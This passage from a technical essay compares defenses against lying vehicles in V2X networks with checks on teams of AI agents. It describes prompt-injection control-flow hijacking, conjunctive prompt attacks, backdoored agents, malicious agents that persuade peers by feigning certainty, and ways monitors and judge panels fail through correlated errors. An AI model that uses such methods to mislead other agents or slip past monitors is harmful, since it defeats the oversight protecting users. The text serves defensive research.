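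The logic is exact, but its inputs are a model's judgments. If the state tracker fails to recognize the key as sensitive, the rule detects no violation and the agent can send the key. The results with Qwen3 suggest how much the models matter. With that model, writing the policies into the agents' instructions gave 86.4% recall and a 20.5% false positive rate, and adding the rules and their supporting components improved on this only modestly.

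The recall figures also include cases in which the underlying agent refused the task on its own. The precision of 97.4% depends on about half of the tasks being harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 27% if 1% of tasks were harmful, and 0.4% if one in 10,000 were. QuadSentinel's checks on every message nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and added about a third to the running time.

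### A second model's opinion

The weakest substitute is to have another model read a message and judge whether it seems reasonable. This check applies most widely, because a model can judge a plan or a summary for which no test or rule exists. It is also the easiest to fool, since the judge reads text that an attacker may have written. QuadSentinel gives the judging models fixed instructions and treats outside text strictly as data, but acknowledges that a carefully written input could still mislead the state tracker.

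A single judge may also block far too many harmless tasks. Without its second review, QuadSentinel blocked every harmful task but also about a third of the harmless ones. Adding the review removed most of these false alarms but let through about 15% of the harmful tasks.

In Anthropic's September proof, agents usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false statements early. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false statement, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Both agents were Claude models, so the second was not necessarily more capable, but its method was more reliable. Where a calculation or test is possible, a judge should run it instead of relying on how convincing the message sounds. A panel of judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

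### When every step is valid

All these checks have trouble catching harm that arises only from a combination of steps. In *control-flow hijacking*, an attacker's text influences which agent acts next and what it does. In the payment example, the researcher, planner and coder pass on the hidden instruction and install the package. Each agent does only what it is allowed to do, so a permission check on each step finds nothing wrong, even though text from a stranger's web page determined what runs on the company's computers.

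In a *conjunctive prompt attack*, fragments that are harmless on their own become harmful when combined in an agent's input. A filter that checks each fragment separately can judge every one correctly and still miss the attack. Yang and colleagues' review of multi-agent security treats such failures as effects of composition, which appear only when agents or steps combine. Jing and colleagues note that a single tool call may look harmless even when the full sequence is unsafe.

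If a car adds a constant offset to every position it reports, its messages agree with one another, and the error can be detected only by checking them against an outside reference such as a map or radar. A compromised agent's plan, code and test report may likewise agree because they all rest on the same false premise, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the error.

The comparison with the car is limited. Each of the car's beacons is false, so one good radar measurement is enough to expose it. A hijacked team of AI agents may send only true messages and take only permitted actions, while the sequence as a whole violates the intention of the person who set the task, and there may be no record of that intention precise enough to check against.

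Checking whole sequences is possible in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A run with 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million groups of three, so a checker needs a way to pick out the combinations that matter. One option is to track where information came from, so that a rule can forbid installing software that only an outside web page has recommended. Yang and colleagues warn that summaries and handoffs can lose the record of where information came from, and a later check then can't apply the rule. A monitor with access to the whole run can recover more of the path the information took, but everyone then has to trust it with all the data.

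A simpler option is to put a strict rule on the final, dangerous action. If the coder can install only packages from an approved list, an instruction to install any other package will fail, however it reached the coder. But the coder also can't install a useful new package until someone approves it.

### Which tasks have a firm enough reference

The vehicle method carries over best to tasks where checking an answer is mechanical and someone other than the agents controls the check. Formal proofs are the clearest case. Translating a program into another language is also a good candidate because the old program supplies the expected results, although this check can miss backdoors and errors on rare inputs. Tasks with an outside record, such as a booking that the airline can confirm, are good candidates too.

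Many jobs can be only partly checked. In the payment team, the company can test the coder's software on trial transactions and compare the coder's report with the tool log. It can check that a sentence quoted by the researcher appears on the web page, but not whether the page's author was honest. It has little to compare the planner's choice of tasks against except another opinion. The same is true of market forecasts, legal strategies and hiring recommendations, which may be proved right or wrong only much later, or never. Rules can still limit what an agent does in such jobs, for example by blocking its access to customer data, but they can't establish that its advice is sound.

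Even where a reference exists, checking an AI agent against it takes more time and setup than checking a car against the laws of motion. CARdea's physical checks took about 0.1 milliseconds, while Maris needed roughly 15 to 34 milliseconds per check. The same laws of motion apply to every car, but Maris's developers had to define the permitted messages and rules separately for each team of agents.

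## Comparing reports and voting among vehicles

If a car warns of an accident 650 meters ahead when the accident is 500 meters ahead, a receiver cannot detect the false distance from that car's beacons alone. The receiver can compare the warning with other cars' reports, or ask other cars to vote on whether to ignore the sender. Either way, the result depends on which cars are nearby.

### Finding the reports that stand out

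In *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks* (2007), Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues proposed a test based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. In their example, cars pass an accident warning back along the road, and attackers exaggerate the distance to the accident so that drivers brake too late.

The receiver calculates how far away each car's report places the accident. It averages the lower half of these distances and divides every distance by that average, which gives a ratio *q*ᵢ for each car *i*. It then divides each ratio by the sum of all the ratios to get *p*ᵢ, which it treats as the probability that car *i* is the attacker.

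Suppose eight of ten cars place the accident 500 meters away and two place it 650 meters away. The ratios are 1 and 1.3 and add up to 10.6, so each of the eight cars gets a probability of 9.4% and each of the other two gets 12.3%. If all ten had agreed, each would have got 10%. The distance between the actual spread *P* and this even spread *P*₀ is

*D*(*P*‖*P*₀) = log₂ *n* − *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ is the entropy and *n* is the number of cars.

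Honest cars also disagree slightly, so the receiver raises an alarm only if this distance is more than *R* times *D*(*P*ε‖*P*₀), the distance that tolerable errors would produce.

With 100 cars, an error margin of 10% and *R* = 2, the test detected attackers who exaggerated by 30% when they made up between 5% and 91% of the cars. Above 91%, the false reports determined what counted as normal.

The alarm shows only that something is wrong, so the receiver uses K-means clustering to pick out the attackers. K-means sorts the reports into groups so that each report is close to the center of its group. The method worked better the more the attackers exaggerated.

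The test can work even when most of the cars are attackers because it assumes that attackers always exaggerate the distance. Without that assumption, if six cars reported 650 meters and four reported 500, the receiver could not tell which group was lying. Raya and colleagues considered only exaggeration because a car that believes an accident is closer than it is will brake early. But early braking can be dangerous too. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that in a platoon, where automated cars follow one another very closely, a false report of braking could cause a collision.

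*Non-Interactive Detection of Malicious Vehicular Network Data* (Di Crescenzo, Ling and colleagues, 2012) describes how to detect false braking reports by treating other cars' movements as votes. Suppose cars A, B, C, D and E are driving in a line, and A reports that it is braking hard. If this is true, B and C must stop before they reach A's reported position. If they drive past it, D and E can conclude from the cars' ordinary beacons, without any extra messages, that A's report was false.

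Each car's vote *e*ᵢ is 1 if its movement contradicts the report and 0 otherwise. The receiver rejects the report if

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*e*ᵢ > *c* Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

The weight *w*ᵢ is larger for cars closer to the supposed event, *x*ᵢ is larger for cars from which the receiver has examined more beacons, and *c* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The method assumes that most voters send honest beacons. It can also be slow, since D may have to wait until C reaches A's reported position, and D then has only the gap between itself and C in which to react.

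### LEAVE: exclusion by vote

A central authority can revoke an attacker's credentials permanently, but this takes time. Raya and colleagues designed LEAVE (Local Eviction of Attackers by Voting Evaluators) to let nearby cars protect themselves in the meantime.

A car that detects misbehavior broadcasts a signed warning. Each receiver adds up the warnings against the suspect and calculates an exclusion quotient:

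*Q* = (sum of the accusers' weights) / (number of neighbors who could have accused the suspect).

An accuser's weight is 1 minus the share of its neighbors that have accused it. If *Q* exceeds 0.5, the receiver ignores the suspect and broadcasts a "disregard" message with four cars' signatures, so that cars farther away can ignore the suspect before they meet it.

For example, if six of ten neighbors accuse a car and nobody has accused those six, *Q* is 0.6 and the receiver excludes the car. If two of the six have each been accused by half of their own neighbors, their votes count half each, and *Q* drops to 0.5, which is too low to exclude the car.

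Raya and colleagues calculated how many colluding attackers it would take to exclude an honest car. Suppose attackers make up a share *x* of the neighborhood and accuse every honest car. If the honest cars do not accuse them back, *Q* = *x*, so the attackers must make up more than half of the neighborhood. If the honest cars accuse every attacker, each attacker's vote has a weight of *x*, so *Q* = *x*² and the attackers must make up about 71% of the neighborhood.

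The same weighting also protects the attackers. Their accusations reduce the weight of each honest vote to 1 − *x*, so the quotient against an attacker is (1 − *x*)². This exceeds 0.5 only if attackers make up less than about 29% of the neighborhood. Between 29% and 71%, neither side can exclude the other this way.

### Stinger: exclusion at a price

In *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (2008), Moore, Raya and colleagues proposed a faster protocol, Stinger, in which one car can exclude another without a vote. The accuser broadcasts a "sting" that names both itself and the suspect, and every car that receives the sting ignores both for a time. The accuser can still receive safety warnings and forward other cars' messages, but it can't send its own. This restriction is meant to deter false accusations.

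An attacker that drives around may provoke stings from several honest cars. To limit the damage, each receiver ignores only the first accuser of any suspect. If A stings a suspect and E later stings it too, cars that already ignore A and the suspect continue to listen to E.

The researchers simulated both protocols with 150 cars driving at an average of 60 km/h in a city area 2.4 kilometers square. Each car had a radio range of 300 meters. The main measure was exposure, the average time an honest car spent within range of an attacker it was not yet ignoring. Without either protocol, exposure to a single attacker was 29.8 seconds.

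| Greatest distance at which a car can detect the attacker | Exposure with LEAVE | Exposure with Stinger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 200 m | 11.4 s | 4.1 s |
| 100 m | More than 25 s | 8.6 s |

LEAVE is slower because several cars have to detect the attacker before they can outvote it. If each car has to come within 100 meters of the attacker to detect it, LEAVE hardly helps. In denser traffic, Stinger became slightly faster but LEAVE became slower, probably because a larger neighborhood needs more votes to reach the quotient.

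Stinger's weakness is false alarms, since a single mistaken car can silence both itself and an honest neighbor. When each car had a 5% chance per minute of wrongly accusing a neighbor, cars ended up ignoring 12% of their honest neighbors. If cars repeated each sting twice to spread it further, the figure rose to 20%. False accusations weren't a problem for LEAVE even at a 10% chance, because one mistaken vote is not enough to exclude a car. This holds only if neighboring cars don't make the same mistake, as they might near tall buildings.

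The researchers also tested deliberate abuse, with attackers controlling 15 cars, or 10% of the total. When the attackers only sent false traffic data, Stinger caused cars to ignore 2.8% of their honest neighbors. When the attackers also stung every honest car they met, the share rose to 21.2%.

False stings against honest cars did limited damage because a car that accepts a sting also stops listening to its sender. Each attacker can therefore make a given car ignore at most one honest neighbor. The false stings also reduced cars' exposure to false traffic data, since cars then ignored the attackers' reports.

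Moore and colleagues suggested combining the protocols but did not test the combination. Cars would use LEAVE unless its delay was too long, in which case they would switch to Stinger. If enough neighbors later voted against the suspect, they would start accepting the accuser's messages again.

### How a few attackers can become a majority

Attackers in the simulation also tried to abuse LEAVE by accusing every honest car they met, but they did not coordinate, and their votes had no effect.

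If 150 cars are spread evenly over the simulated area, a car has about seven others within 300 meters, and on average fewer than one of them is an attacker. The chance that at least four of the 15 attackers are near the same car is less than 1%. The chance would be somewhat higher in real traffic, which bunches together, but scattered attackers would still rarely have enough votes in one place.

Attackers who travel together do not have this problem. Once their group is larger than the number of signatures that a disregard message needs, they can sign messages against any car. Moore and colleagues did not simulate this because they considered it clear that the group would remove every honest car it met.

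LEAVE needs an honest majority around every car at every moment, so an honest majority across the city is not enough. Five attackers are only about 3% of the 150 cars, but they would be a majority of a typical car's seven neighbors.

Raya and colleagues recommend an extra check on disregard messages, in which the receiver counts the signatures across several messages and acts only if more than half of the neighborhood has signed. This would stop five attackers in heavy traffic, where a car may have 30 neighbors, but not on a quiet road at night.

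### One car with many votes

In a Sybil attack, a single attacker votes under several identities, so it needs no accomplices. V2X vehicles identify themselves with pseudonym certificates, which are short-lived credentials that prove a vehicle is authorized without revealing which vehicle it is. An attacker that can use *k* of these certificates at once can cast *k* votes and outvote any group of fewer than *k* honest cars.

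Raya and colleagues say that a car with several keys does not affect LEAVE, because the protocol excludes keys rather than cars. That may be true of exclusion, but an attacker with five valid certificates could still cast every vote by producing all the signatures for a disregard message itself.

Di Crescenzo and colleagues acknowledge the problem for a version of their method in which cars send explicit votes, and say that preventing multiple votes would require a separate security mechanism. Taking votes from ordinary beacons does not remove the risk. In the braking example, A could invent B and C and broadcast beacons showing both of them stopping behind it. D and E would then count two false votes for an event that never happened.

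Stinger would fail as well, because it relies on silencing the accuser along with the accused. An attacker with 20 spare identities could use each to silence a different honest car and still have its original identity left.

Physical evidence offers some protection against invented cars. An invented car has to claim a position, and a nearby car's radar may show that the position is empty. Signals from supposedly separate cars may also come from the same place. An authority could limit how many certificates a vehicle can use at once, but a car with fewer pseudonyms is easier to track.

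### When cars share sensor data

In *collaborative perception*, cars exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. The data usually comes from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A car can send its raw scans, a list of detected objects, or a *feature map*, which is an intermediate result from the neural network that detects objects. Feature maps use less bandwidth than raw scans and keep more detail than a list, but they have no speed or position field that a receiver could check against physical limits.

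*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defense called ROBOSAC. A car first detects objects using only its own data. It then adds data from a random group of other cars and compares the two results. If they are similar enough, it uses the combined result. Otherwise, it tries another random group.

If a share *η* of the other cars are attackers, a random group of *s* cars contains no attacker with a probability of about (1 − *η*)ˢ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one such group, the car needs

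*N* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (1 − *η*)ˢ)

attempts, rounded up. With 20% attackers, groups of three and a target of 99%, it needs seven. Each attempt took 27 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics card, so seven fit into the 200 milliseconds between scans.

The formula overestimates the chance of success for small teams because it treats each choice of car as independent. If one of five cars is an attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four excludes it, so each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The formula puts that chance at 41%, which gives nine attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. The true chance with nine attempts is 87%, and the researchers measured 89%.

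Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on simulated traffic at an intersection. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections:

| Data used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Everyone's data, including one attacker's, with no defense | 39.7 |
| The car's own data only | 63.5 |
| ROBOSAC, with up to seven attempts | 77.3 |
| The car's own data and that of three cars known to be honest | 78.0 |

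Without a defense, sharing data was much worse than not sharing it. ROBOSAC recovered nearly all the benefit of sharing. It doesn't need an honest majority because it compares each group with the car's own view instead of counting votes, and it could find an honest partner even when four of the five other cars were attackers. However, it works only if the attack noticeably changes the result. Li and colleagues warned that future attackers might find subtler methods, though they knew of none at the time.

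### Adding or removing a single car

Early attacks on shared perception were easy to notice because they filled the scene with false objects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, presented at USENIX Security 2024, that an attacker could instead add or remove one vehicle at a chosen place. The attacks succeeded in at least 86% of simulated cases when cars shared raw scans or feature maps. When cars shared lists of objects, removing a vehicle almost never worked, because any honest car that detected the vehicle would put it back on the list.

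The researchers also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and replayed it with the attacks added. In one case, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching car, and Apollo reported a collision.

Their defense, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), has each car share a map that marks areas of the road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver raises an alarm if the combined data places an object in an area that another car marks as free, or shows nothing in an area marked as occupied. One honest car with a clear view is enough to expose the attack. The study reports that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%, although its results for individual types of attack in simulation were about 81% to 84%.

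CAD can't help if no honest car can see the place the false data describes. This was rare at short range in the simulations, where honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 meters of the target car and 95.6% within 30 meters. Working out who sent false data is harder than detecting it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat a majority vote by sending false data only to its target. The other cars receive accurate data from the attacker, so they honestly vote that it is behaving well.

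### Newer defenses, and an attack that evades them

Three systems extend these ideas. *GCP* (2025) checks whether shared data is consistent over time as well as between cars. *CP-Guard+* (2025) looks for attackers in the feature maps before the car combines them. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) searches for a group of cars that agrees with the car's own view, without needing to know the share of attackers, and adjusts its threshold as conditions change. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, argues that consistency checks between cars should be a core requirement of such systems.

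Most of these defenses treat the car's own view as reliable, but an attacker might be able to inject false signals into its lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the previous moment's result as the reference. The system randomly divides all the cars, including the receiver, into two groups and tests whether each group's combined data matches that reference. Each attacker has a one-in-two chance of landing in the other group, so a group contains none of the *k* attackers with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. If a quarter of the tests pass, there are probably two attackers. The system then identifies them from how often each car's group has passed.

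With five cars, this method took an average of 2.5 tests per scan, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every attacker, even when four of the five cars were malicious. It wrongly accused 6% of honest cars when two of the five were attackers, and none at the other numbers of attackers tested.

The system takes much longer with larger groups, needing about 100 scans with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20. At ten scans per second, 500 scans take 50 seconds, but Raya and colleagues calculate that two cars approaching each other at 100 km/h are in radio range for only about 11 seconds. The system also assumes that the first result is correct.

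In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) demonstrate the subtle attack that Li and colleagues had warned about. It shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a meter per scan. Each shift looks like an ordinary measurement error, but a series of them can make the target vehicle's software predict that a car in the next lane is about to cut in. In driving simulations, the target braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. In another test, the attack made a stopped car in the target's lane appear to be outside it, and the target braked late in 4 of 10 runs.

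With thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate, ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of these attacks, which is no better than guessing. CAD detected 4.6% when the shift was under half a meter. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square meters to allow for normal errors. Moving a 4-meter-long car half a meter sideways places it over only 2 square meters of free road, so the attack stays below that limit.

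The researchers' own defense, PoseGuard, examines only the parts of the feature map around objects close enough to affect the car's driving. At the same false positive rate, it detected 58% to 84% of these attacks in simulated data and about half in data from real roads. It relies on the attacker having to amplify its data to outweigh what honest cars report about the same object.

An attacker can avoid detection by not amplifying its data, but the attack then works less often. In tests on single scans, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of attacks without amplification. Attacks without amplification moved the object to roughly the intended place 42% to 68% of the time, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack, with amplification.

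A car could avoid the attack by ignoring other cars' data about objects that its own sensors detect clearly. But it would have to judge when its own sensors are good enough, and the researchers say that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without also losing the information about hidden objects that data sharing is meant to provide.

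## Comparing answers and voting among AI agents

Cars that compare reports observe the road from different places with different sensors, so one car's error seldom appears in another's data. AI agents can also check one another, but agents on a team often run on the same model and read the same documents, so they may all give the same wrong answer even without an attack.

In a *majority vote*, several agents answer the same question separately and the group adopts the most common answer. In a *debate*, they read one another's answers, criticize them and revise their own, often over several rounds. A *reviewer* approves, rejects or corrects another agent's work without doing the task itself. Some teams borrow *fault-tolerant protocols* from distributed computing, which keep a group of computers in agreement even if some of them send false messages.

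### What a majority vote gains

Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four of them are wrong is

Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 4 to *k* = 7,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of seven. This comes to about 3.3%, so the vote makes a sixth as many mistakes as a single agent. If all seven always err together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and six of the agents add nothing.

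In a simple model of the cases in between, the agents all give the same answer on a share *c* of the questions and err independently on the rest. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.2*c* + 0.033(1 − *c*), and *c* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the vote is wrong 9.8% of the time, three times as often as with independent errors.

Malicious members do similar damage. The table assumes that they always vote for the wrong answer and that the honest agents' errors are independent.

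| Malicious agents among the seven | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 100% |

When two of the seven voters are malicious, the vote is already less reliable than one honest agent working alone.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

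*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. For this panel it gives 2.2 votes. More judges would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Other ways of counting the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

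The test deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of the "errors" may be defensible interpretations. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Newer and better models won't necessarily fix this. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

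An average correlation can also fail to show how often all members of a group get the same question wrong. No vote can pick a right answer to such a question, so the accuracy of a vote cannot exceed 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that all members get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups can have identical correlations between every pair of members and still differ in *β*.

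Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 2% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. In further tests, every model tested failed on the same 7.9% of coding tasks and the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure comes from only 17 of 330 problems, and some of those could have a wrong answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail. In one comparison, however, a mixed group with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality.

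The same problem affects a reviewer. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test the common advice to pick a reviewer from a different model family. They studied 15 open models and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

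An example shows why the benefit is so small. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each checker's error rate fell to 15%, both would accept 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each checker separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses a shared error when both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each checker's answers are consistent.

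### Teams with one faulty or malicious member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues placed one faulty agent in each of six existing multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions to make it produce subtle errors or corrupted its messages on the way to the other agents, usually changing a fifth of the lines. The systems worked on coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts, and their performance was scored from 0 to 100.

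Systems in which agents pass work down a chain lost 23.7 points on average, compared with 10.5 for those in which agents talk as equals and 5.5 for those in which a higher-level agent oversees the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which can compare several versions of an answer. Part of the difference may be due to the tasks, because one of the two chain systems did only coding, the task that suffered most from errors, while both systems with a higher-level agent did all four tasks.

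The researchers then tried two remedies. The *Challenger* gives each agent an added instruction to question the work it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors in it. The table gives the percentage of coding problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
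| Agent with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Both remedies recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the honest agents could have found many of the errors earlier if told to look. They were still easy to mislead with false claims. In one case, a comment that the bug was fixed was enough to get the faulty code accepted.

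These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. The remedies did much worse in a later test, in which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (*INFA-GUARD*, 2026) planted agents that tried to persuade the others of wrong answers. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after three rounds of discussion.

| Questions | Model | No defense | Challenger | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
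| Common sense | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Common sense | Qwen3-235B | 79.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 18.0 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| School mathematics | Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 15.9 | 16.1 |

With Qwen3, neither remedy helped much on common-sense questions, and attacks on the mathematics questions succeeded more often with the remedies in place. Zhou and colleagues were comparing the remedies with their own system, which they had more reason to tune. Still, the results suggest that a remedy for clumsy errors may not stop an agent that argues for its answer.

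Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *Among Us* with the ROBOSAC study on vehicles, combined five specialized versions of a small Qwen model with one malicious model. They made the malicious model with prompts, additional training on wrong answers, training with reversed rewards, or direct changes to the model's internal activity. They tested these teams on ten datasets, and performance fell by an average of 7.1% on reasoning and 7.9% on safety.

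The way the models worked together strongly affected how much damage the malicious model did. Some of the systems use a router, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it, so no other model checks the answer when the router picks the malicious one. The malicious model cut the average score by as much as 35% in one router system, but by at most 4.8% in a debate.

Yang, Ding and colleagues also tested ways to exclude the malicious model. Before a debate started, the models could vote on which members looked suspicious. Alternatively, an outside model scored each model's first answer and removed the lowest scorers. Across all the systems, the defenses restored about 95% of the original performance. Outside supervision did better overall, but in debates voting did about as well.

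The recovery figure may overstate how well the defenses counter attacks, because removing weak answers can help even when no model is malicious. One system solved 64% of coding problems with no malicious model, but 88% with a malicious model and an outside supervisor, so undoing the attack cannot explain the whole improvement. The systems faced only one malicious model in these tests. Without a defense, five malicious models reduced performance by 88% on one safety dataset and 59% on school mathematics.

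### Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

Agents can also compare an answer with the reasoning given for it. *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) used this comparison to detect a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes an agent misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. In the paper's tests, the rule was to choose option C whenever a multiple-choice question contained the letters "cf".

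When asked which force keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun, the compromised agent reasoned correctly that it was gravity, then chose option C, electrical force. A second agent, told to look for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, noticed the mismatch. This check worked even if the second agent had the same backdoor, because the trigger affected how it answered questions but not how it reviewed other answers.

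The method detected 77% to 97% of the triggered answers, depending on the dataset and model, and wrongly flagged fewer than 9% of normal ones. If one answer in 1,000 were triggered, and the method had 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate, only about 3% of the answers it flagged would be triggered ones.

The tests involved only two agents and a crude backdoor that changed the answer but left the reasoning intact. An attacker could train a model to write a false argument for option C, and the reviewer would find no contradiction. The check is like comparing a car's reported speed with its reported positions, which exposes a false speed only if the attacker hasn't falsified the positions to match.

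### Protocols that tolerate malicious members

Fault-tolerant protocols assume a limit on the number of malicious members. As *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explains, work on distributed computing in 1982 established that a group needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* malicious ones. This means that fewer than a third of the members can be malicious, so a group of seven can tolerate two.

Suppose *n* members, *f* of them malicious, exchange votes over a network with unpredictable delays. A member cannot wait for all *n* votes, because the malicious members may never send theirs, so it has to decide after receiving *n* − *f*. But the *f* missing votes may all belong to honest members with slow connections. The member would then have *f* malicious votes and *n* − 2*f* honest ones. The honest votes outnumber the malicious ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

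If members may crash but never lie, 2*f* + 1 members are enough to tolerate *f* failures, so a group of seven can tolerate three. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses this weaker requirement for language models by treating their errors as accidental. That may suit a team in which a member occasionally makes mistakes, but prompt injection can make an agent lie.

Both limits concern whether a protocol can ensure that all honest members settle on the same answer. That answer will still be wrong if they all made the same mistake. In the earlier voting example, two malicious agents out of seven are within the one-third limit, yet the majority is wrong 26% of the time.

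Language models also have trouble reaching agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Even with no malicious members, only 41.6% of the groups succeeded. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Merely warning the better of the two models tested that there might be malicious members lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

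Adding malicious agents made agreement even rarer. They mostly caused the discussion to run out of time and seldom led the group to a wrong number. The two models were small by current standards, and larger ones may well do better. But a few lines of ordinary software could solve the version without malicious agents in a single round, for example by always choosing the lowest number. It seems wiser to let ordinary software run the protocol and use the models only to propose answers.

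*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language models can tolerate far more faulty agents than the one-third limit allows. Its method gives more weight to more confident agents, and it reached the right answer with six faulty agents out of seven. However, the "faulty" agents were mainly weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 in a group with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also chose ten questions per task that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. The result doesn't contradict the classical limit, which covers agents that lie in the most damaging way possible.

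### Persuasion by one confident member

A malicious agent can exploit confidence weighting by claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the confidence-weighted method with four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that always reported 100% confidence. On common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% because they gave up correct answers when the adversary reported more confidence than they did.

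Lee and colleagues' alternative ignores the confidence agents report. Each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, discards a set number of the lowest-scoring answers that rank below its own, and then revises its answer. In the same setting, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. That test used only 30 questions, but the method also held up better than confidence weighting on 100 mathematics problems.

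The discussion did little to improve the strong agents' answers, however. Most of the benefit came from not being misled, which an agent could also achieve by working alone. The method also requires many more model calls. Seven agents need seven calls to answer a question separately, but 49 with three rounds of scoring and revision.

Another version by Zheng and colleagues estimates confidence from a model's internal activity instead of its statements. This should be harder for a persuasive agent to fake, but it requires access to every model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

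A false conclusion can also keep spreading after the agent that started it is gone. Zhou and colleagues call an honest agent that has adopted a false conclusion "infected", because it passes the conclusion on in good faith. When a defense dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through agents' memory and 30% higher for attacks through their tools than when it also dealt with the infected agents. An infected agent resembles the honest car that started moving because of another car's false report, except that the car's own broadcasts were true.

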